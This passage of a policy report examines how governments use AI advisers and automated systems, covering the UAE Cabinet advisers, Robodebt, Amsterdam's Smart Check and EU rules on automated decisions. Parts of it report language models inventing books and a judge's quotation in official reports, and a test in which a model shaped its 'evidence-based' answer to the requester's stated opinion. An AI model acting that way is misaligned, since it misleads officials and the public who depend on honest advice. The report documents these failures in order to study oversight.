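- They estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each matter before the Cabinet.
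- They compare it with practice in other countries and with national priorities.
- They make recommendations, using only an approved set of inputs and sources.
- They follow up on decisions and how well government bodies carry them out, at any hour of the day.

By this description the advisers are on step 3, with some monitoring added. All 32 could run on one language model with different instructions. They would then share its errors, and might offer a narrower range of opinions than a reader would expect from 32 advisers. The announcement doesn't identify the model, the supplier or the person who approves the sources. That person has a good deal of influence, because the advisers can't mention a critical report they can't read. The government has promised to keep Cabinet matters confidential but has not promised to publish any recommendations.

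Ministers also backed a second system that day, this one "to issue Cabinet decisions" under a framework of rules. It will draw on agentic AI and on the 32 advisers. Its stated purposes are continuity of work and fast decisions. The announcement omits the most important detail, who has to approve a decision before it binds anyone. Its wording would fit at least four approval arrangements.

| What the system might do | What a minister has to do before the decision takes effect | Still advice? |
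|---|---|---|
| Prepare the official text after ministers have agreed | Agree to the decision at a meeting | Yes, or just clerical work |
| Draft decisions between meetings for ministers to sign | Approve each one | Yes (step 3) |
| Send out decisions that take effect after a deadline | Nothing | No (step 4) |
| Issue decisions within limits the Cabinet set earlier | Nothing | No (step 5) |

The first two arrangements are more likely, since many cabinets already approve routine matters on paper between meetings and an AI could speed this up. But the last two are also possible, because the April plan calls for more autonomous decision-making and Sheikh Mohammed described the government's decisions in September as "continuous". Until the government publishes the approval rule, nobody outside it can tell whether the system is an adviser.

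Even if ministers must approve every decision, their approval may provide little oversight. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. Ministers can't have considered each one at length, and in any country they rely on officials for such work. A system that prepares decisions around the clock would give them more to approve and less time for each, unless they met more often or sent back more drafts.

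Voters in the UAE can't remove the Cabinet. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, who appoints the prime minister with their approval. The Federal National Council is mainly advisory, and half its members are elected by citizens whom the rulers select. The Cabinet AI Advisor may well improve policy, and ministers may check its work carefully, but this human oversight would not be democratic. A democracy that copies the design would have to add democratic oversight, such as a parliamentary committee that can see the AI's recommendations and question the ministers who followed them.

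### Tools in parliaments and drafting offices

AI systems without a title often have better-defined tasks, and more is known about what they do. Stokel-Walker describes several that help make laws.

The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible filibustering, so that staff can compare the content much faster. In the Chamber of Deputies, a project called GENAI4LEX-B summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Grouping amendments takes judgement, because two that differ by one word can have opposite effects. Flagging filibustering is even more sensitive. Delay is one of the few ways a parliamentary minority can oppose a bill, and whether a hundred amendments are obstruction or serious objections is a political question. If the presiding officer used the flag as a reason to cut debate short, the AI would influence a procedural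 decision, a kind of decision that Bresciani and Palmirani wanted to leave entirely to people. Members can at least see the amendments and challenge the presiding officer in public.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a program that analyses and classifies legislative material, by adding an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. With access to several models, staff can compare answers, as Špecián suggested, and the chamber depends less on one company. But the influence of AI also becomes harder to trace, because each office can put its own questions to a different system. Voters are unlikely to know where a bill's wording came from, although they can still remove a deputy whose bill they dislike.

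New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested a more limited use of AI in 2025. The AI wrote first drafts of explanatory notes, which tell members of parliament and the public what each clause of a bill does. A mistake in a note could mislead a member who reads it instead of the bill. But the people who check the note also wrote the bill, so, like the staff of the child abuse hotline, they have information that the system lacks. The office treated the trial as a proof of concept and noted concerns about over-reliance and control of its data.

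A mistake in Estonian gambling legislation let online casinos avoid tax in 2026, costing the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public had used "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it, to build an AI tool for finding mistakes in draft laws. The tool flagged the problem, and Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

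This is a good use for an AI adviser, because its advice is easy to verify. Once somebody points to the faulty clause, a lawyer can read it and see whether the casinos owe tax. Nobody has to trust the tool, and parliament makes the correction. We can't tell from one success how many false alarms the tool raises or how many errors it misses, and both would matter to an office that had to check every warning. But the case supports Caputo's hope that AI can make a government easier to check. The tool improved democratic oversight even though no public body had adopted it.

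### Drafting rules with Gemini

AI drafting raises harder questions for agency rules because they can bind people without a new vote in the legislature. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting the text that supports its rules. Stokel-Walker attributes this to Daniel Cohen, a department lawyer, as reported by the news organisation ProPublica.

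In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and give reasons for its final choice. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the reasons or the procedure are inadequate. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that drafting with AI could expose rules to such challenges. He was shocked by how casually officials acknowledged using AI this way.

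It matters whether officials have their reasons before they ask an AI for a justification. Suppose they study the evidence on truck brakes, decide to relax a standard and ask Gemini to write up their reasons. They can check the draft against their own thinking. If they decide to relax the standard without settling on reasons and then ask Gemini to supply some, they get a plausible justification that played no part in the decision. Agencies could do this before AI, but it took staff weeks, and some of them might have objected. The finished document looks much the same in both cases, but dated records of the prompts would help a judge tell them apart.

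American voters have more ways to respond than citizens of the UAE. They elect the president who appoints the transportation secretary, they can comment on a proposed rule, and affected people can sue. These checks take time, so if AI lets an agency write rules much faster while courts and commenters work no faster than before, more rules will take effect before anyone has examined them properly.

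### Ministers who consult chatbots

AI advice is least visible when a minister consults a chatbot alone. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes attempts to find out about such use in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, mostly through freedom-of-information requests. These requests oblige public bodies to release documents unless an exemption applies.

The magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. There were only seven fairly simple questions, including what digital inclusion means, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Nothing in the list suggests that ChatGPT was making policy. But the question about small businesses shows how it could influence policy, because a minister might fund training if the answer is that businesses lack skills, or subsidies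 if the answer is that AI is too expensive. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious", a ground for refusing requests that are unreasonable or too burdensome. Kyle's questions therefore may not be typical of how ministers use chatbots.

In Germany, AlgorithmWatch asked for prompts that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had written in his official capacity. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. But Wildberger told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses them, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas and asks it to organise them and add two or three more. He then thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times.

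Both statements can be literally true if the ministry counts this as private thinking. But a digital minister who spends an hour a day organising ideas is probably thinking about digital policy some of the time. His request for two or three more ideas also gives the chatbot some influence over which options he considers. In the example of the three benefit reforms, this is when someone would choose A, B and C as the reforms to compare. A civil servant who suggested Reform C would probably leave a memo in the file, whereas under the ministry's reading a chatbot's suggestion would leave no official record.

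AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests of how language models respond to the kind of prompts officials write, though its article does not name the models. In one test, a model answered two emails about regulating AI, both of which asked for an evidence-based answer. The first, in the name of a centre-left politician's office, favoured strong rules, and the model answered that the evidence better supported strong rules. The second, in the name of a centre-right politician's office, expressed concern about the burden of regulation, and the model found better support for caution. Because the emails differed in both name and opinion, it is unclear which changed the answer, and AlgorithmWatch stresses that the effect did not always appear. Even so, a minister who gives a chatbot his own views, as Wildberger describes, should expect it to present some of them as findings.

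Without records, it is hard to tell whether a government relied on AI for a decision. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs whose odd figures led observers to work out the formula behind them. Several chatbots gave much the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch admits that the connection can't be proved. The formula was simple enough for an economist to have devised it quickly, and chatbots may suggest it for the same reason. Logs of the kind Forethought proposes could show whether officials got it from a chatbot.

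Parliaments can also ask governments about their use of AI, as members of Germany's Left party have repeatedly done in written questions. The government's reply of October 2025 mostly referred them to material it had already published, such as its public register of AI projects. A register can show that a ministry has a chatbot, but not what a minister asked it.

A request about a particular decision might be harder to deflect than one about a minister's habits. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, for example, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a planned pension law and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He didn't name the tool. Because the law is plainly official business, a member of parliament could ask which tool it was, what he typed and whether the bill used any of its wording. The government could answer only if somebody had kept the text, so officials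 have to be required to keep such text before a right to request it can work.

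## What inquiries and audits found about automated government

Outsiders rarely learn what a minister typed into a chatbot. A public inquiry can demand documents and question officials under oath, and an audit office can put the same questions to every department, so their reports are better evidence than government announcements. Most inquiries so far have examined software older and simpler than a language model. But the tribunals, ombudsmen and parliamentary committees that failed in those cases are the kinds of bodies that would have to oversee an AI adviser.

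### How Robodebt produced debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the method:

1. Software took a person's income for a whole year from tax records.
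2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each fortnight's share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they couldn't, the agency demanded money back.

Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She would need records that might be years old to clear herself, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

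Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes it as little more than an existing process for matching tax and benefit records, with the human investigators taken out. It is still relevant to AI advice because the scheme lasted more than four years even though anyone with the worker's payslips could show that the average was wrong. A fault in a language model's advice would usually be much harder to show.

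The scheme also resembled step 4 on the scale of authority, where a decision takes effect unless a human objects. Here that human was the benefit claimant, who had less information than the agency and often no lawyer.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people, probably because of a different definition of who was affected. The court later referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

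### Why the warnings failed

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme started. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to use what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a paper noting that the plan would need new legislation.

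A few weeks later the version for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely assured ministers that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet's spending committee approved it in March. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had not acted corruptly, but that a general manager in the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had deliberately misled the other department's officials while they were preparing the Cabinet paper.

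An AI adviser might not have helped the ministers here. An accurate summary of the Cabinet paper would have repeated the false assurance. The adviser would have needed the 2014 legal advice to catch the problem, and one restricted to approved documents, like the one the UAE has described, would have had access to that advice only if somebody had approved it.

Claimants then began to win cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider individual benefit decisions. Many rulings rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Carney argues that the government gamed this form of review to avoid accountability. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings and that departments bring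 them to senior officials' attention.

By Christmas 2016 the agency was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Press criticism grew, the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make changes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed. The royal commission found that officials had given the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but falsely explained that it concerned a different proposal. The anti-corruption investigators later found that a deputy secretary in the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigation did more harm than a failed inspection usually does, because it gave ministers an independent report to cite. Green's objection that reviewers can make a bad system harder to challenge applies to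 watchdogs too.

The press and parliament did not stop the scheme either. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, answered media criticism partly by using information about individual benefit recipients, which the royal commission called an abuse of power. Parliamentary committees held inquiries, but Carney writes that they had neither the expert submissions nor the staff to find the legal flaw.

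### What stopped Robodebt, and what came out later

In September 2019, with one claimant's challenge before the Federal Court, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone, and the court ruled for the claimant in *Amato v Commonwealth*. The department's own lawyers had questioned the legality of averaging nearly five years earlier. One reason the court case succeeded where other checks had failed is that the government had to defend the legal basis of the debt, whereas the Ombudsman had relied on officials' account of it.

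Finding out what officials had known took longer still. When the Federal Court approved an A$112 million class action settlement in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. A new government, elected in 2022, set up the royal commission, which published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The last payments are due in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

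A settlement is not a court finding that officials knew they were breaking the law, and nobody is likely to be convicted. The anti-corruption investigators could not use key admissions from their own investigation in a criminal trial, so they did not refer the two officials for prosecution.

To address the failures it found, the royal commission recommended that Cabinet proposals include legal advice, that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, that a body have the power to audit automated decisions, and that algorithms be made available to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. It did not accept the commission's further call to repeal the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. The misleading 2015 paper was a Cabinet document, and AI briefings for a cabinet might be too.

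Carney considers how the reforms would handle a future scheme like Robodebt that was inaccurate but legal. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, so they might have no legal grounds to stop such a scheme. He doubts that it would have ended under the old system without a change of government. He thinks the reforms have restored good ways to correct individual errors but do less about errors built into a whole system, and that the workings of a new scheme could still remain secret.

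### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. The model's role was formally only advisory, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Foreign nationality raised the score, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. The officials saw a high score but not the reasons for it, so they had little basis for disagreeing.

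The model was only one cause of the harm. Officials also pursued groups of parents by hand, and the tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that one missing payment or document could cost a family a whole year's benefit. A false suspicion could therefore lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

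A lawyer for some of the parents had been contesting decisions since 2014. In March 2017, a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and parliament did not see it until 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but the tax authority did not compensate them. Whereas a court ended the Australian scheme, the highest Dutch administrative court helped keep the policy going for years by accepting the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

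Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, working with two members of parliament, eventually forced the release of the documents. The government admitted in 2019 that it had wronged parents. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, but voters went to the polls two months later and the same prime minister stayed in office.

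The resignation did not prevent similar problems elsewhere in the Dutch state. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in February that the probation service had stopped using its risk assessment tools after government inspectors found errors in them. The most serious error made the tools underestimate the risk that people would reoffend. In 2020, researchers had warned the justice ministry that one of the tools used postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background.

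### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From 2019, Amsterdam tried to do better by developing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation, a job that caseworkers were doing. The Pulitzer Center has published a detailed account by journalists who obtained several versions of the model and the results of its live trial.

The city's developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city hoped it would flag fewer people, find more real errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

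It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

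In the first test, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. Afterwards it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and internal tests suggested it was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

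These gains disappeared in real use. In a pilot that began in 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. It flagged more people than before, was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Some of this reversal may be due to chance, because a sample this size includes few wrongly flagged people in each group. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city could not show that the system was fair, and in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The work cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved the project.

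Smart Check is the best example here of oversight working before many people were hurt. The pilot compared the system with humans, had a clear test of success, and had a politician who was willing to end it. But the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development, and had no vote on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said that the many technical checks had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all.

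Stopping the pilot also left the caseworkers' bias in place. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The city still has to decide how to deal with that bias, which is harder to remove than an algorithm that can be switched off in a day.

### Invented sources in official advice

Language models can fail in a different way, by citing books and court judgments that don't exist. In March 2025 the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø was consulting residents on a plan to reorganise its schools. Journalists could not find much of the research behind the plan, and a professor named as the author of one book said he had never written it. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI.

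In the second case, Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a nonexistent book outside her field. He found many more invented references. The report also contained a made-up quotation from the judge in *Amato*, the case that had ended Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of the fee.

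The department maintained that the report's recommendations still stood. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even when a source cited for it is false. But if removing the sources doesn't change a recommendation, readers may wonder whether the sources played any part in it. The US transport department's plan to have Gemini draft the justification for its rules raises the same doubt.

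In both cases someone outside the government found the errors, which neither the commissioning body nor the supplier had caught before publication. Checking whether a book exists takes minutes, so public bodies could easily require it. That check would not catch a model's misdescription of a real study, because noticing that requires a reader who knows the subject. Confidential advice has no outside readers, so if the Tromsø report had gone only to the mayor, the professor would never have seen his name in it.

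### What auditors know about current use

Audit offices look at ordinary use as well as scandals, and many of their reports show that governments don't have a full list of their own systems.

US federal agencies must publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found gaps in these inventories. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports GAO's May 2026 finding that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. Its first public inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses at the IRS, the tax agency, as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could learn about fewer than half.

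GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Caputo cites 3,611 uses across the federal government, which suggests that growth has continued. Earlier inventories were often unreliable. For the 2022 fiscal year, GAO found complete information from only five of 20 agencies, and two agencies had listed systems that turned out not to be AI. Counts also give little idea of how important the uses are, since a tool that sorts emails counts the same as one that picks taxpayers for audit.

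Britain's public register of algorithmic tools relies on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe their tools. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists the standard as mandatory for central government. In February 2026 a minister said the register was still being introduced in phases, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending for the House of Commons, wants the technology department to do more to make public bodies comply. The National Audit Office's last broad survey, published in March 2024, is now largely out of date. It found that AI was not yet widely used, although 70 per cent of the bodies surveyed were testing or planning it, according to the office's *Government encouraged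 to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*.

The British standard covers tools that interact with the public or significantly influence decisions. Departments must judge whether a tool is that influential, which is easy for a system that scores benefit claims but much harder for a chatbot that a minister uses to organise ideas. An adviser with a lot of authority in practice could stay off the register because its users believe they make up their own minds. Laboratory evidence on deference suggests that such beliefs are often wrong.

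The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) has the clearest figures on risk assessment, though they are now two years old. It covers 70 organisations that had used 433 AI systems between them.

| What the Dutch auditors asked | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many systems were still experimental? | 167 |
| How many were in regular use? | 120 |
| For how many had the organisation weighed the risks against the opportunities? | Fewer than half |
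| How many were in the public Algorithm Register? | 5 per cent, or about 22 |

The Netherlands created the register after the childcare benefits scandal, so leaving out 95 per cent of the systems is a poor result, even if many were only trials. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because a higher classification brings stricter duties under European law. In slides on the audit, van Noordt (2024) quotes one organisation that had rated its simpler systems as "minimal" risk without a formal assessment and expected to reclassify some of them later.

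According to Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city had analysed the model for bias, and equal treatment was one of its advantages. The live pilot then produced a different result. Even an entry written honestly can be wrong a few months later, so somebody has to update it with the results of real use.

### Who caught what, and how late

| Case | Early warning | What brought the problem to an end | Delay after the warning |
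|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, late 2014 | Court challenge and new legal advice, late 2019 | Nearly five years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents' lawyer, from 2014 | Journalists and members of parliament, 2019 | About five years |
| Dutch probation tools | Researchers, 2020 (about the use of postcodes) | Government inspectors, early 2026 (mainly about underestimated risk) | About six years |
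| Smart Check | Participation Council, March 2022 | The city's own pilot, November 2023 | 20 months |
| Tromsø school plan | None known | Journalists, March 2025 | Found during the consultation |
| Deloitte report | None known | An academic, August 2025 | About a month after publication |

Somebody raised a serious objection early in all four cases that involved scoring or debts. The researchers who warned about the Dutch probation tools, however, pointed to a different fault from the one inspectors later judged the most serious. The objections came from government lawyers, affected citizens, their representatives and outside researchers, none of whom had the power to stop the system. More transparency would have helped the public, but Robodebt's managers already had the warning in writing. An early warning is more useful if somebody independent must receive it and the agency must reply publicly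 by a fixed date.

People discovered the invented references much faster because the reports were public, the errors were easy to prove, and finding them required no access to the software. Benefit claimants had none of these advantages, and each saw only one letter about one debt. It took a lawyer, a journalist or an inquiry to connect the cases. Publishing tribunal rulings and complaint statistics would make such patterns visible sooner.

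No single institution was reliable. An ombudsman cleared Robodebt after officials misled him. The Dutch Ombudsman identified injustice but had little effect, and the Dutch parliament missed the problem for years, although two of its members helped expose it. Relying on any one watchdog to oversee AI advisers is therefore risky. It would be safer to give several institutions independent access to the same records, especially if a court or an audit office can get the documents without relying on the department's explanation of them.

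These cases can't show how often automated government fails, because governments set up inquiries after disasters, which leaves out the systems that work. The hundreds of systems in the audit reports may include very few like Robodebt, or many whose faults have gone unnoticed.

The cases that reach an inquiry also tend to involve errors that the people affected could see. People who get a letter demanding a debt they don't owe are angry, and sometimes they sue. But they don't know to complain when a system fails to tell them about a benefit they could claim, or when a policy briefing leaves out a good option. Omissions like these are the hardest failures to detect, and they are the kind an AI policy adviser is most likely to cause.

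To estimate a failure rate, auditors would have to pick systems at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and check their results against the original files. They would need a complete list to choose from, but at the last Dutch count, the public register listed only one system in 20.

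## National and European rules on when advice becomes a decision

A court could end Robodebt because a statute specified how officials had to work out a person's income. A court reviewing an AI adviser's output may first have to settle whether that output is a decision. If it is, the person affected may have a right to an explanation and a human review. If it is only advice, those rights usually apply to what the official does next, and nobody has to justify the advice itself.

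### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts *solely automated decisions*, which are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes safeguards. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

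In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an agency to avoid all this by having an official sign each decision. *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

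The Court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, calculating it was already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would have owed her none and the bank generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

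As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved. If lenders often ignored it, the same score would only be advice. Courts can therefore use the ruling to recognise a system's de facto authority, at least when it evaluates a particular person.

An agency might use a model to score benefit claims for risk of fraud and have caseworkers decide whether to suspend payment. If they suspend 97 of every 100 claims that score above 80, the score is probably a decision, even though a person signs every suspension. If they check payslips and suspend only 40, it is probably advice. The Court set no threshold, so lawyers could argue either way about 75. An agency that wants to defend its system needs records of how often officials depart from the score. But the suspension rate alone could mislead a judge, because caseworkers could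 lower it by choosing a few claims at random and not suspending them.

Unlike SCHUFA, which was separate from the bank, a benefits agency may both calculate the score and make the final decision. An agency that does both can't claim not to know how the score was calculated. This weakens the Court's argument about missing explanations but not its reading of the word "decision", so the ruling would probably still apply.

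Even then, the agency might be able to keep the score, because parliament can authorise it by law. Claimants would mainly gain *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

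If the minister choosing among the three benefit reforms has adopted the AI adviser's top-ranked option every time for ten years, the adviser has at least as much influence as SCHUFA. Article 22 still does not apply, because the ranking compares effects on large groups and evaluates no identifiable person. Someone who loses money under Reform C does so because of a new statute and a later decision on their own claim. If the adviser used individual benefit records to make its forecasts, other parts of the GDPR would govern that use, but the ranking would still not be a decision about any one claimant.

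### French and Italian limits

In 2018 the French parliament allowed public bodies to take decisions about individuals using only an algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, accepted this in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), subject to several conditions:

- The public body must tell people that an algorithm produced the decision, and explain its main features on request. If secrecy rules prevent this, the body can't rely on the algorithm alone.
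- People must be able to appeal, and whoever reconsiders the decision can't rely only on the algorithm.
- The algorithm can't use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.
- The body must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person.

From the last condition, the Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the public body's control and approval can't be the sole basis for a decision about an individual. This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, because a model that learned from past cases and then stays fixed doesn't revise its rules in use. Most language models stay fixed between versions. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle for them, because nobody can yet describe in detail how a language model reached a particular answer.

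These conditions apply only when no human takes part. Another French rule also covers advice. When an algorithm contributes to a decision about an individual, the public body must, on request, disclose how far and in what way it contributed, which data it used and how it weighted them. This is close to disclosing how much de facto authority the system had. Officials may find that hard to do honestly, since advice influenced people in experiments even when they often rejected it.

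Italy's Law 132 of 2025 confines AI in public administration to a supporting role. Article 14 requires agencies to respect the decision-making power of the person in charge, who remains solely responsible for the result. People must also be able to find out how the system works and trace its use. A separate article leaves it to judges to interpret the law, assess evidence and issue rulings. Italy's highest administrative court had already ruled in 2019 that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject an automated decision.

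The Italian law rules out systems on steps 4 and 5 of the scale of authority, where a choice takes effect without an official's approval. It does less to stop an official on step 3 from approving everything, because it has no test like SCHUFA's for how strongly the official relied on the advice. Making that official solely responsible could even turn them into what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

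### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 regulates systems mainly by their intended use. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems. The provider, which develops the system, must manage its risks, test its accuracy, check its training data and make it keep logs. The deployer, which uses the system, must give trained staff the authority to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Anyone seriously harmed by a resulting decision can ask what part the system played.

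Article 14 covers human oversight. The official text, on European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, especially when it gives recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
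- stop it safely.

This list would rule out a system that shows a caseworker only a score and an "approve" button. But a system can meet the standard even if its overseers rarely catch mistakes, because Article 14 regulates what the design allows them to do. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the focus on providers for neglecting other causes of overreliance, including the setting in which people use the system. It also finds the duty on awareness hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the screen, but not that the official is aware of it.

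These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and European Parliament (2026) records it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), sets these dates:

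| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety parts of products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before the relevant date, if their design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 |

A benefits agency that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design would therefore have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, its claimants would have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

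### What Annex III covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May, and the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) still called them a draft in September. The guidelines state that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. This makes the AI Act broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which an agency can avoid by giving a person a real say in the decision. A provider can still claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people.

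The draft includes examples of tools that a caseworker might use on a benefit claim.

| What the tool does | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags a claim for a caseworker to investigate for fraud | High-risk |
| Answers legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
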